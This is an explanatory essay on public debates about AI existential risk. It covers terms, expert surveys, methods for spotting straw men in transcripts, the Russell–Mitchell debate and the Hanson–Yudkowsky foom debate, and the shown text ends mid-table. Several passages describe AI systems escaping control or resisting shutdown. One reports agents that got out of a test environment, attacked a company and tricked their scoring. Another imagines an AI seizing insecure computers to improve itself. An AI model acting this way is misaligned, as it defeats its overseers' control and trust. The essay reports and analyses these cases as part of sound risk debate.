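# High-Profile Public Debates on AI Existential Risk and How the Participants Misread One Another

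## The question in dispute and the positions people hold

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or make humanity permanently lose control of its future. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Since 2008, well-known researchers and writers have argued about it publicly on a blog, in a Facebook thread, in open letters and on a stage in Toronto. They fall loosely into the concerned, who think the risk deserves priority, and the sceptics, who think it does not.

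In many of these exchanges, a speaker answered a claim the other side had not made. This is an easy mistake because people use "AI risk" to refer to several separate questions, and because members of the same camp often hold their position for incompatible reasons.

### The basic terms

"Existential" covers more than extinction. A virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would an AI system that took permanent control of the world and left people alive but powerless. A war that killed a hundred million people would not be one if the survivors could rebuild. "Risk" does not imply a high probability, so someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% can both speak of an existential risk.

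Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds humans at almost all cognitive tasks. A system would qualify if it beat the best physicists, programmers and negotiators at their own work, but not if it only beat every grandmaster at chess. Superintelligence is more demanding than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means something like human-level ability, though definitions vary. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, defined AGI as a system better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 using a looser definition, a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of them thought that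 such a system already existed.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an innocent-looking failure in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference from its behaviour during training.

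The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any goal. A system might understand human ethics better than any philosopher and still work only at computing digits of pi. The thesis is about whether such a system is possible, not how likely engineers are to build one, so a critic who replies that engineers would know better than to build it is disputing a different claim.

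Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give a capable agent reason to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A system that runs a warehouse and one that proves theorems would both get further with more computers and with nobody turning them off. This would be true even if neither system hated people or had a built-in will to live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this thesis and the orthogonality thesis in 2012, and much of the case for concern depends on both. Only 21% of the experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had heard of instrumental convergence, so some experts who reject the conclusion have probably never encountered the argument.

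Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, hundreds of firms might improve their systems in public view over twenty years. In a fast or "local" one, a single laboratory's system might redesign itself over a few weeks and far surpass all others. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers about this in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than staff at the leading laboratories, who may know more about it but also have more reason to believe in it.

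### Five questions that run together

People who argue about AI risk are usually arguing about at least one of these:

1. Can people build AI that far exceeds them?
2. If so, when?
3. Would such AI be dangerous by default, meaning without a special effort to make it safe?
4. Would people make that effort in time, and would it work?
5. What should governments, companies and researchers do now?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) shows why it is useful to consider the claims separately. It breaks the case for concern into premises and gives each one a probability. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the premises include that people will be able to build and afford systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that some misaligned systems will seek power, that some of that power-seeking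 will scale until it permanently disempowers humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

The probability that all the premises of an argument hold is the product of their individual probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. With four premises, someone who gives 80% to each ends up at about 41%, while someone who gives 80% to three and 10% to the other ends up at about 5%. These two people agree about most of the argument but would look like opposites in a debate. Carlsmith put less weight than earlier writers on a sudden jump in ability, so evidence against a fast takeoff does not refute his argument. He set aside the question of what to do.

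Few experts now seem to deny that people can build very capable general AI. In a small Cybernews poll, 3.9% said that nobody could build AGI.

Experts' forecasts of when AI could do all human work depend heavily on how the question is worded. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI venues since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people; in 2022 the answer had been 2059. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. Most readers would take these for the same question, yet the answers are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*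 (2026), a review of the field, lists such effects of wording among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Debaters can therefore cite the same survey to argue that AI will reach this point "within twenty years" or "not until the end of the century."

On whether AI is dangerous by default, Bengio and colleagues hold that AI could escape human control only if it had the abilities to do so, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. They judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities, but their evidence stops before December 2025 and is now dated. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, around 700 of about 1,200 agents took part, mostly to work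 out how the test scored them and how to trick it. The incident was far from a permanent loss of control, but it makes it harder to maintain that AI systems only do what their makers want.

Whether people would make AI safe in time depends partly on institutions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. In the written reasons behind the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting. That question has little to do with computer science, and it looks like a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change people's minds.

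Answers to the other questions don't determine which policy a person will support. Someone may rate the danger high and still oppose a pause, for instance because they expect a less careful rival to carry on. Someone else may think superintelligence is fifty years away and still want safety research to start today. AI Impacts asked survey respondents which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Respondents were much less divided on AI safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

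### What the concerned are concerned about

Some people fear that a misaligned AI system could hide what it is doing, resist shutdown and escape human control. Most people think of this "rogue AI" scenario when they hear the phrase "existential risk", and it is the one sceptics most often attack.

Others fear misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a virus. Here the system does what its user wants, so alignment with the user offers no protection. Still others fear that people will gradually lose control by handing decisions to systems that do the job well enough, until nobody can take the decisions back. This could happen without anything visibly going wrong. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and treat it separately from the active kind. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed often raised another worry, that AI would concentrate power in a few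 hands.

These fears call for different answers. "We can always unplug it" is a reply, good or bad, to the fear of rogue AI. It doesn't address the case of the man with the virus, because he would not want to unplug the AI.

People who worry about existential risk from AI also disagree about the odds. In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of large AI laboratories. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% and called even that absurdly high. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, so the interviews are evidence of the range of views but little else. Worried people also disagree about what to do, with some wanting to stop the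 development of superintelligence and others running the companies that are trying to build it.

### Why the sceptics are sceptical

One group of sceptics thinks that superintelligence is far off, usually because present methods lack something essential. Of the researchers in the Cybernews poll, 52.4% thought that even AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. A second group accepts that very capable AI may come soon and expects engineers to keep it under control, much as they did with aircraft. Bengio and colleagues report versions of both views, one that AI will never gain the necessary abilities and the other that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour before it does harm. New evidence of rapid progress would weaken the first group's argument but would not affect the second group's.

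Other people think present harms such as fraud, bias, surveillance and lost jobs matter more. They can hold this position without having any view about superintelligence. Researchers at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% of 3,718 answers named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use and 8.8% named misinformation. Karanam takes this as a corrective to the headlines, which it is when the subject is what occupies researchers. It is much weaker evidence that they think the risk is small, since a person can believe in a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and still name something else as their main worry.

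Even calling an AI risk "catastrophic" does not show which camp someone belongs to. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. A catastrophe there could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, so these estimates do not necessarily support the camp concerned about existential risk. Environmental harm and unemployment were among the risks that stayed above 10% even with practical countermeasures.

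### The people who recur

The same nine people turn up in many of the exchanges.

- Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that one AI project could suddenly outrun the rest of the world.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone.
- Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, led AI research at Meta for years and left in late 2025 to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. He thinks that human-level AI needs new designs and that people can make those designs controllable.
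- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and argues that machines with fixed objectives are unsafe.
- Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, the research institute Mila and the non-profit LawZero, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. He and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton.
- Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk.
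- Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, studies how far machine abilities resemble human understanding.
- Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute and works on the harms of existing systems.
- Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that language models produce text without understanding it.

### Expert opinion in 2026

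Experts still disagree widely. Bengio and colleagues, whose senior advisers include Hinton, Russell and the prominent sceptic Arvind Narayanan, describe the risk as uncertain in likelihood and potentially extreme in severity, and report that some experts find human extinction plausible while others find it implausible. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2100. The median expert said 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid, so much of the apparent disagreement about danger may be disagreement about the speed of progress. AI Impacts asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and got a median of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Portfolio reports that about half of the respondents gave less than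 10% and about a quarter gave 25% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part in an earlier round because many of the questions took the doomers' perspective for granted. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four different wordings produced similar answers in 2023. This partly answers the complaint about wording, but doesn't address who responds to the survey. Only about a tenth of the nearly 20,000 researchers invited to the latest round did so, and AI Impacts itself thinks that its sample has too few people from the leading laboratories.

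## How to find a misreading in a debate transcript

To find out whether two debaters understood each other, it is better to analyze the transcript claim by claim than to watch the debate, since a viewer who already agrees with one speaker will tend to find the other's replies beside the point. Surveys measure how far apart experts are, not whether they understand each other. Claim-by-claim analysis comes from the study of argumentation, a field between philosophy and linguistics, and is not specific to AI.

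The Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020) is a useful text to practise on. In this podcast conversation, Russell defended concern about AI, and Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, explained his doubts. They agreed about a good deal and had plenty of time, but they still accused each other of attacking straw men.

### Taking an argument apart

The first step is to split each turn of speech into separate arguments, since one turn often contains several. When the host asked Pinker whether superintelligence threatened humanity, Pinker said that the concept was obscure, that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, that stories about runaway machines depend on absurd engineering, and that worrying about extinction takes attention away from climate change and nuclear war. Any of these claims could be true even if the others were false.

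The next step is to write each argument as premises and a conclusion. Pinker's argument about runaway machines comes out roughly like this:

1. In the frightening scenarios, designers give a machine a single goal and control of the world's infrastructure, without testing it first.
2. Nobody designs even a car that way. A car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine.
3. (Unstated) Machines with several goals and proper testing would not be dangerous in the way the scenarios describe.
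4. So the scenarios give no reason to worry about real AI.

Premise 3 is not in the transcript. Speakers often leave out a premise they take for granted, and philosophers call an argument with such a gap an enthymeme. The analyst has to fill the gap charitably, with a premise that makes the argument as good as possible and that the speaker would still accept. Carelessness here makes the speaker look foolish, while too much generosity produces a better argument than the speaker had, a mistake that *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014) calls the iron man.

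*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) uses the standard distinction between linked premises, which support a conclusion only jointly, and convergent premises, which are separate reasons for it. Premises 1 to 3 above are linked, so the argument fails if any one of them does. Pinker's four arguments are convergent, so Russell could refute the one about runaway machines and the other three would still support Pinker's conclusion.

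The next step is to link each reply to the premise it attacks, which shows whether people are answering each other. Russell replied that the number of goals was a red herring. However many goals a machine has, they add up to a ranking of possible futures, and the people who list the goals will leave something out. Nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, he said, but plenty of people would be upset if a machine changed it. An optimiser tends to push whatever the list omits to extreme values, because doing so helps it achieve the listed goals. He doubted that testing would catch this, since Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a bug.

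All of this attacks premise 3. Pinker answered that the scare stories all involve a single goal. That defends premise 1, which Russell had not attacked. Each was saying something sensible, but for that stretch they were no longer arguing with each other.

Inference Anchoring Theory, a notation used by linguists, ties each argument to the moves in a conversation that produce it, so that "No, it doesn't" counts as a conflict with a particular earlier statement and not with the speaker's position in general. Annotators used it for QT30, a collection of thirty episodes of the BBC panel show *Question Time*, to mark where one statement supports, conflicts with or rephrases another. Misreadings are easy to miss among the rephrasings, because an annotator who marks a reply as a rephrasing has already decided that the second speaker understood the first correctly.

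The last step is to ask whether the first speaker would accept the paraphrase. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who founded the pragma-dialectical school of argumentation theory, included a similar requirement in their rules for reasonable discussion. Anyone who attacks a standpoint must attack the one the other party actually advanced. They wrote their rules for people trying to resolve a disagreement. Debaters on a stage are usually trying to win over the audience, so they can't be expected to follow this rule, but an analyst can still check whether they did.

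A speaker's agreement with a summary of their view doesn't prove that the summary is accurate. Many theorists have assumed that a straw man never fools its target, since people can't be persuaded that they meant something they didn't. But Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, points out that some accounts of the fallacy allow for a speaker who accepts the distortion. A tired podcast guest, for example, may well agree to a summary that concedes half their case.

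### What counts as evidence

An earlier statement is usually the best evidence of what someone meant, because the speaker made it before knowing what the opponent would say. Russell suggested dropping the word "intelligent", on the grounds that Pinker used it to mean behaving as we would wish. But earlier in the conversation Pinker had said that what you want and how to get it are logically independent questions, and that the ability to reason does not by itself supply moral goals. He plainly did not believe that intelligence guarantees goodness, so Russell's paraphrase was too strong. It did have some basis, since Pinker had also said, of AI that avoids idiotic side effects, "That's what intelligence consists of".

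An immediate correction shows that the speaker objects, but not that the objection is fair, since calling something a "straw man" is also a good way to avoid an awkward point. Russell complained that Pinker was knocking down one straw man after another. Pinker replied that one of his examples, a machine that gives people tumours in order to cure cancer, came from Russell's own book. Russell later said it was another straw man to suppose that anyone serious expects AI to have a will to dominate. Both men had a point, because they were talking about different examples.

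Later clarifications are often the clearest statements available, but the speaker has had time to think and may have changed the claim. If someone says in April that they never meant what everyone heard in February, a reader can safely conclude only what they believe in April.

### Five kinds of misreading

A substituted claim is stronger or weaker than the one the other side made, or different from it. Russell said he had heard Mark Zuckerberg and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni reply that people who are against AI are against safer cars and better medical decisions. He answered that people concerned about the risks of AI are not against AI, any more than an engineer who worries about meltdowns is against electricity. If Russell reported the argument correctly, it clearly substituted opposition to AI for concern about its risks.

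Most of the literature on straw men is about substitutions of this sort. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, distinguish three forms. The ordinary straw man misrepresents what an opponent said, while the weak man reports it accurately but picks a poor argument when better ones were available. In a hollow man, the speaker makes up an argument and attributes it to opponents, often with a phrase like "some people say". If Russell is right that no serious thinker expects machines to crave dominance, Pinker's attack on that idea was a hollow man. His use of the tumour example was at worst a weak man, since Russell did write it. Attacking a weak argument can be worthwhile, because a bad argument that many people believe needs an answer too. It becomes a fault when the speaker then treats the better arguments as refuted.

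Aikin and Casey also observe that the only way to detect a straw man is to know the correct representation. This is a serious handicap for a debate audience, most of whom have not read the books.

Sometimes one side defends the logic of an argument while the other disputes one of its premises, so premise and inference get confused. Bostrom once imagined a machine with the goal of making paperclips that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Russell defended the inference that if somebody gives a powerful optimiser the wrong goal, the result is a disaster. Pinker agreed that such a machine would be a menace, but disputed that anyone would be stupid enough to build it and put it in charge. A listener who heard only Russell's answer would have thought that Pinker denied the inference.

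A shifted question is an unannounced move from whether the risk exists to when it will come, what policy to adopt or what matters more. Pinker also argued that fear of AI takes attention away from climate change, but this was not a shifted question, because he announced it as a further point. It would have been a misreading if he had offered it as proof that AI is safe.

Shifted meaning occurs when the two sides use the same word in different senses. In arguments about AI, that word is usually "intelligent". This kind of misreading is the hardest for participants to notice, because every sentence sounds like an ordinary disagreement.

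Finally, a speaker may explain why opponents say something instead of answering their argument. A remark about motives is a misreading only if it replaces an answer. In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a 2022 column in Quanta Magazine, Mitchell remarked that to many outsiders the alignment field looks something like a religion, with revered leaders and unquestioned doctrine. AI could still be dangerous even if that description were entirely accurate. But Mitchell did not rest her case on the remark, and the same column contains a real argument against the orthogonality thesis.

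### Handing the work to a language model

Doing all this by hand for a two-hour debate takes days, and researchers have started using language models to do it. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* describes a program that works in much the same order as a human analyst. It identifies the main conclusion, traces the premises that support or attack it, returns to any statements it has not connected, and then proposes premises that the speaker left out. Some of these proposals are trivial, and a person has to remove them.

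Other papers add a check on the logic. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) uses DeepSeek v3.2 to connect a stated premise to a claim in one, two or three intermediate steps, then translates the results into logical formulas. For comparison, it also has the model write premises that leave the claim unsupported or contradict it. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) tells a model to translate arguments from debate topics into logic without adding, merging or rewriting any premise. This is sensible because a model that is allowed to improve premises can make almost any argument work.

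*ReviewScore* (2025) comes closest to the problem of misreading. It deals with peer reviewers who criticise a scientific paper on mistaken grounds. A model writes out the reviewer's criticism as premises and a conclusion. Once this is translated into logic, a solver checks whether the conclusion follows, and a language model judges whether the reconstruction is faithful to what the reviewer wrote. If either check fails, the system tries again. Because every finished argument has to be valid, the system often adds a premise of the form "if A, then B". This is useful for debates because the inference becomes a premise that people can openly accept or reject.

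The solver's check of the logic is as good as a proof, at least for the formulas it receives. The check for faithfulness is less certain because it relies on one model's assessment of another's paraphrase. Faithfulness is the part that matters in a debate, since a valid deduction from premises that neither speaker held is no help.

### Ready-made arguments for each side

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is the best template for the concerned side's case because it gives a complete argument and states every premise. An analyst can compare some of those premises with the sceptics' replies to see which replies address the argument, and at which premise.

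| Premise | A sceptic's reply to it |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build and afford AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion | Mitchell: nobody has a clear idea of what superintelligence is, and general intelligence is a very long way off |
| Some capable, misaligned systems will seek power in order to achieve their goals | Pinker: a machine does not have to protect itself or dominate anyone, and engineers will test it first |
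| Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers humanity | Pinker: the unpredictability of people and the physical world would trip up the machine too |
| Permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe | Neither of them disputes this |

The template also exposes replies that miss the argument. Carlsmith tried to avoid relying on "utility function maximization", the idea that a machine assigns a score to every outcome and seeks the highest total. He also put little weight on one actor coming to dominate the world. Refuting either idea therefore does not refute him. Friendly summaries can also lead to misreadings. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* warns that its claims are closely related but not identical to Carlsmith's, so an objection to the wording of one may not apply to the other.

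Because the overall probability is a product, the disagreements most worth debating are those that could change a premise's probability by the largest proportion. Cutting someone's confidence in any premise from 40% to 20% halves their total, while cutting it from 95% to 90% lowers the total by about a twentieth. Carlsmith acknowledges that he is giving subjective probabilities to loosely defined claims in an argument of many steps. With so many steps, a person who lowers each estimate a little out of caution can reach a total much lower than they would have given if asked directly.

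The sceptics have no single argument like this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs popular counterarguments from non-academic discussions, partly because academic writers had given them little or no attention. It deliberately does not attribute the premises to anyone in particular. Each reconstruction is a plausible line of thought that someone might accept in full or only in part. The paper is therefore a good checklist of what a sceptic might be assuming, but very poor evidence of what any particular sceptic said. Someone who hears Mitchell make one of the claims and attributes the whole argument to her has created a straw man.

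The difference between the two templates may explain some of the bad temper in these debates. Carlsmith's premises are linked, so a sceptic can reasonably attack just one. Sceptics' arguments, like Pinker's, are mostly convergent, so people concerned about AI risk have to answer them one at a time, and the next one can look like a change of subject.

### Russell against Mitchell, February 2021

Munk Debates' *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks* is a 48-minute podcast released on 3 February 2021. Russell spoke for the motion, which was the title followed by "of our time", and Mitchell spoke against it.

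The organisers had made Russell's position unclear before either speaker began. Munk Debates' *The Rise of Thinking Machines Debate*, the episode's introductory page, describes a group of scientists who think we are "not far off" from superintelligent machines, then lists Russell as the speaker for that side. Eight months earlier, Russell had told Pinker that he was certainly not one of those who think superintelligence is imminent. He expected it later than most experts did and was reasonably confident only that it would come by the end of the century. He also said he didn't find it particularly plausible that AI would destroy us, because people would probably get early warnings and act on them. But he argued that they would act in time only if somebody talked about how things could go wrong.

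Two written accounts describe what followed. One is a short notice by the Computing Community Consortium, a computing research body on whose council Mitchell sat. The other is *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a longer post on a forum popular with the concerned. Put together from the two, Russell's argument was roughly this:

1. Engineers build AI to pursue fixed objectives, such as getting as many clicks as possible.
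2. Nobody can write down everything that people value in a single objective.
3. A machine can be very good at pursuing an objective whether or not that objective is good for people.
4. (Unstated) A machine that is good enough at this will damage whatever the objective leaves out, and people will not be able to stop it.
5. So making AI more and more capable in this way could end in catastrophe.

He compared the situation to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his family. Mitchell's main reply went like this:

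1. A truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean, even when their instructions are incomplete.
2. (Unstated) A machine that understands what people mean will do it.
3. A machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to finish a simple task would not be doing what anyone meant.
4. So it would be a mistake to call such a machine superintelligent.

Both conclusions can be true, because Russell's is about what a machine might do and Mitchell's is about what to call it. In her later column for Quanta Magazine, Mitchell quoted Russell's definition, under which something is intelligent, roughly, if it picks the actions that it can expect to achieve its objectives, given what it has perceived. The machine that burns up the universe easily meets that definition but not Mitchell's, because she counts common sense and social judgement as part of intelligence. If both speakers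 had said "capable" whenever they meant "intelligent" in Russell's sense, Mitchell's conclusion would not have affected his argument.

Her argument assumes, without saying so, that a machine that understands what people intend will act on it. If that were true, a capable enough machine would be safe, and her argument would bear on Russell's. But understanding an intention is different from acting on it. Russell reportedly answered that powerful systems could plausibly pursue harmful goals as well as good ones, and that "good" is very hard to specify, which suggests this distinction but doesn't state it. A reader who commented on the forum post was more direct, writing that an AI might learn to tell what we say from what we mean and still not revise the goals its training gave it, just as people can discover that their parents wanted them to want something else and keep their own desires.

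The post concludes that Russell and Mitchell had not identified a real disagreement about powerful autonomous systems. On this view, Russell was talking about machines that can steer the future and Mitchell about machines that are friendly or helpful. This reading is generous to Mitchell, but it doesn't fit what she had written before the debate. Her claim in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019) was about how minds work. She wrote that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, and that one can't easily separate it from emotions, desires and a sense of self. She thought a machine with general intelligence would have to develop its objectives through life in human society, and that common sense and values would temper how it pursued them. She admitted that she couldn't prove this. In 2022 she was still arguing that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports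 the idea of a pure intelligence whose goals someone has to insert.

Her better argument, then, is this one:

1. General intelligence can't exist without common sense, values and social judgement.
2. A machine can only acquire these by growing up, in some sense, among people.
3. A machine that has them will not pursue an objective to the point of catastrophe.
4. So a generally intelligent machine would probably be safe.

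This argument does contradict Russell's, because its first premise denies that a machine can be both very capable across the board and indifferent to people. The dispute is about fact, so rewording the claims won't resolve it. Mitchell also differs from Pinker, who accepts that intelligence and goals are separate but doubts the danger for other reasons, so the two need separate answers.

Two months after the podcast, Harris interviewed Mitchell in *Existential risk from AI* (2021). He disagreed with her and mostly asked questions. When he asked her to summarise the case for concern, she said that superintelligent AI might make decisions that threaten the human race because it lacks our values or our common sense, so people think we should prepare now. Harris called this "bang on", at least superficially. She then gave Russell's example of a machine that has to solve climate change and decides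 to kill all the humans. Harris objected that he had never taken the mistake to be that obvious. He understood the danger to be that a machine would find a solution so convoluted that nobody saw the harm coming. He had accepted her paraphrase and had to take part of it back a minute later, a weakness in the paraphrase test that Stevens's work suggests we should expect.

Mitchell called Harris's version "a good counter-argument" to what she was saying, and added that she hadn't seen that kind of subtlety in Russell. But Russell had made the same argument in his conversation with Pinker, with his point about the colour of the sky. So Mitchell had been attacking a weak version of Russell's case, probably without knowing it. Russell had made this easy for her by writing the climate change example himself, because readers remember a machine that kills everyone to cut emissions much better than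 they remember an argument about omitted variables.

Harris also tested Mitchell's third premise, that a machine with a social upbringing would be safe, by bringing up sociopaths. She thought them a poor analogy for machines, since even sociopaths have emotions and grew up among people, but she agreed that they can do great damage. That is a problem for her premise, because it means that a social upbringing is not enough to make a machine safe. When Harris asked whether a superintelligence that people had raised badly could be an existential risk, she said that it was possible and "very distant".

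By then much of the disagreement had become one about dates and priorities. In 2019 Mitchell had put general AI "many decades, if not centuries" away. Many AI researchers now expect it much sooner, so this part of her case has aged badly. The podcast is hard to judge on the same point. According to the Computing Community Consortium, Mitchell said that superintelligence was not a short-term existential risk because we are far from reaching it, and that surveillance, bias and untrustworthy systems deserved attention instead. But the printed quotation has "a short-term existential risk" in square brackets, which means the writer supplied those words. If they match what she meant, she was answering a question about timing, which is fair when the motion says "of our time". Without them, one can't tell whether she denied the danger or only said that it was not close.

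The remaining crux is whether a machine can outperform people at planning, research and persuasion without acquiring something like human values. Anyone convinced that it can would have to give up Mitchell's best argument, while those who decide it can't would have little reason to fear Russell's optimiser, though they might still fear the people who own it.

### Who writes the post-mortems

Every step of this involves judgement. Another analyst could supply a different unstated premise for Mitchell, for example that a machine which understands people will *usually* do what they mean, and the sharpest objection to her would then be much weaker. The best protection against supplying the wrong premise is to write it down where the speaker's allies can see it and object.

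A harder problem is that people who analyse these debates usually have a side. Of the two accounts of the 2021 podcast, one comes from an organisation that Mitchell helped to run and the other from a forum where most regulars share Russell's worry. The forum post is fair-minded, and it correctly distinguishes the two senses of "intelligent", but it turns Mitchell's scientific claim into a point about English usage, which people worried about AI risk can accept much more easily. Some commenters were less kind. One suggested that Mitchell simply used "intelligence" as a word of approval, so that true intelligence had to go with everything nice. That comment attributes a motive to her instead of addressing her argument.

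The same imbalance affects commentary on the 2023 Munk Debate in Toronto, in which Mitchell took part. Some of the most detailed post-mortems came from people who had sided with her opponents. They are often right about a misreading, but they have read far more of one side's work than of the other's. They will recognise a distortion of Russell's views at once but may not know Mitchell's earlier writing well enough to notice a distortion of hers. An analyst who finds that all the misreadings in a debate came from one side should read more of that side's work before publishing.

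## Hanson and Yudkowsky on a sudden intelligence explosion, 2008

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, about whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it would outmatch the rest of the world, a scenario known as "foom". They exchanged posts in June, then wrote on most days from mid-November into December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts, along with the comments each man left on the other's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the book, but readers can find Hanson's views there in his own words.

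Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a good deal at the start. Hanson listed what he took to be common ground, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that it would bring almost unprecedented risk, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

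### Yudkowsky's argument from feedback

Yudkowsky saw natural selection and human thought as two kinds of optimisation, meaning a search that finds rare good designs among a huge number of bad ones. In both cases, the process itself stayed roughly constant while its products got better. Natural selection produced cats, but the cats did not improve natural selection, and people who invented science still think with much the same brains as the first farmers. There were rare exceptions, such as the evolution of sex, which changed how natural selection itself worked.

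Yudkowsky thought an AI that could rewrite its own code would be different. Suppose someone gives an AI the seemingly ordinary programming job of writing a better method for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses the old method in its own thinking, it can install the new one and do its next job with a better memory. That job might be to improve the memory again. Yudkowsky called this recursive self-improvement, and he wanted to keep the term for machines that rewrite how they think. He thought applying it to the invention of farming blurred an important difference.

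Yudkowsky did not think self-improvement always led to an explosion. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up once but then can't improve itself further. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes to itself and stalled. But above some threshold, he expected each improvement to make further ones easier.

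Yudkowsky compared a sudden intelligence explosion to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. Such a reaction dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more, but keeps growing if each leads to 1.0006 more. Enrico Fermi calculated that the reaction would become self-sustaining between the fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers, even though the last layer was much like the others.

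An AI might cross its own threshold without having a brilliant idea. Yudkowsky imagined one improving itself so slowly that its next set of changes would take fifty years. It could take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent more of them legally. Having thousands of times as much computing power would also make every later improvement to its code worth more.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns would not run out too soon came from biology. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and evolution did not need more and more time for each step towards them. He argued that if a blind search could get that far without steeply diminishing returns, a search guided by insight should too. This seems like the weakest step in the argument, because how hard a problem is for evolution is weak evidence of how hard it is for a programmer.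 Yudkowsky admitted that insightful design might face diminishing returns where evolution had not, but he considered this a small loophole.

### What the feedback looks like in numbers

A simple equation makes the argument easier to follow. It is an illustration, and neither man used it in this form:

dy/dt = y^k

Here y is the AI's ability, t is time, and dy/dt is how fast the ability grows. The exponent k measures how strongly present ability speeds up further progress. If the AI starts with y = 1, the doublings take this long:

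| k | Time from 1 to 2 | Time from 2 to 4 | Time from 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
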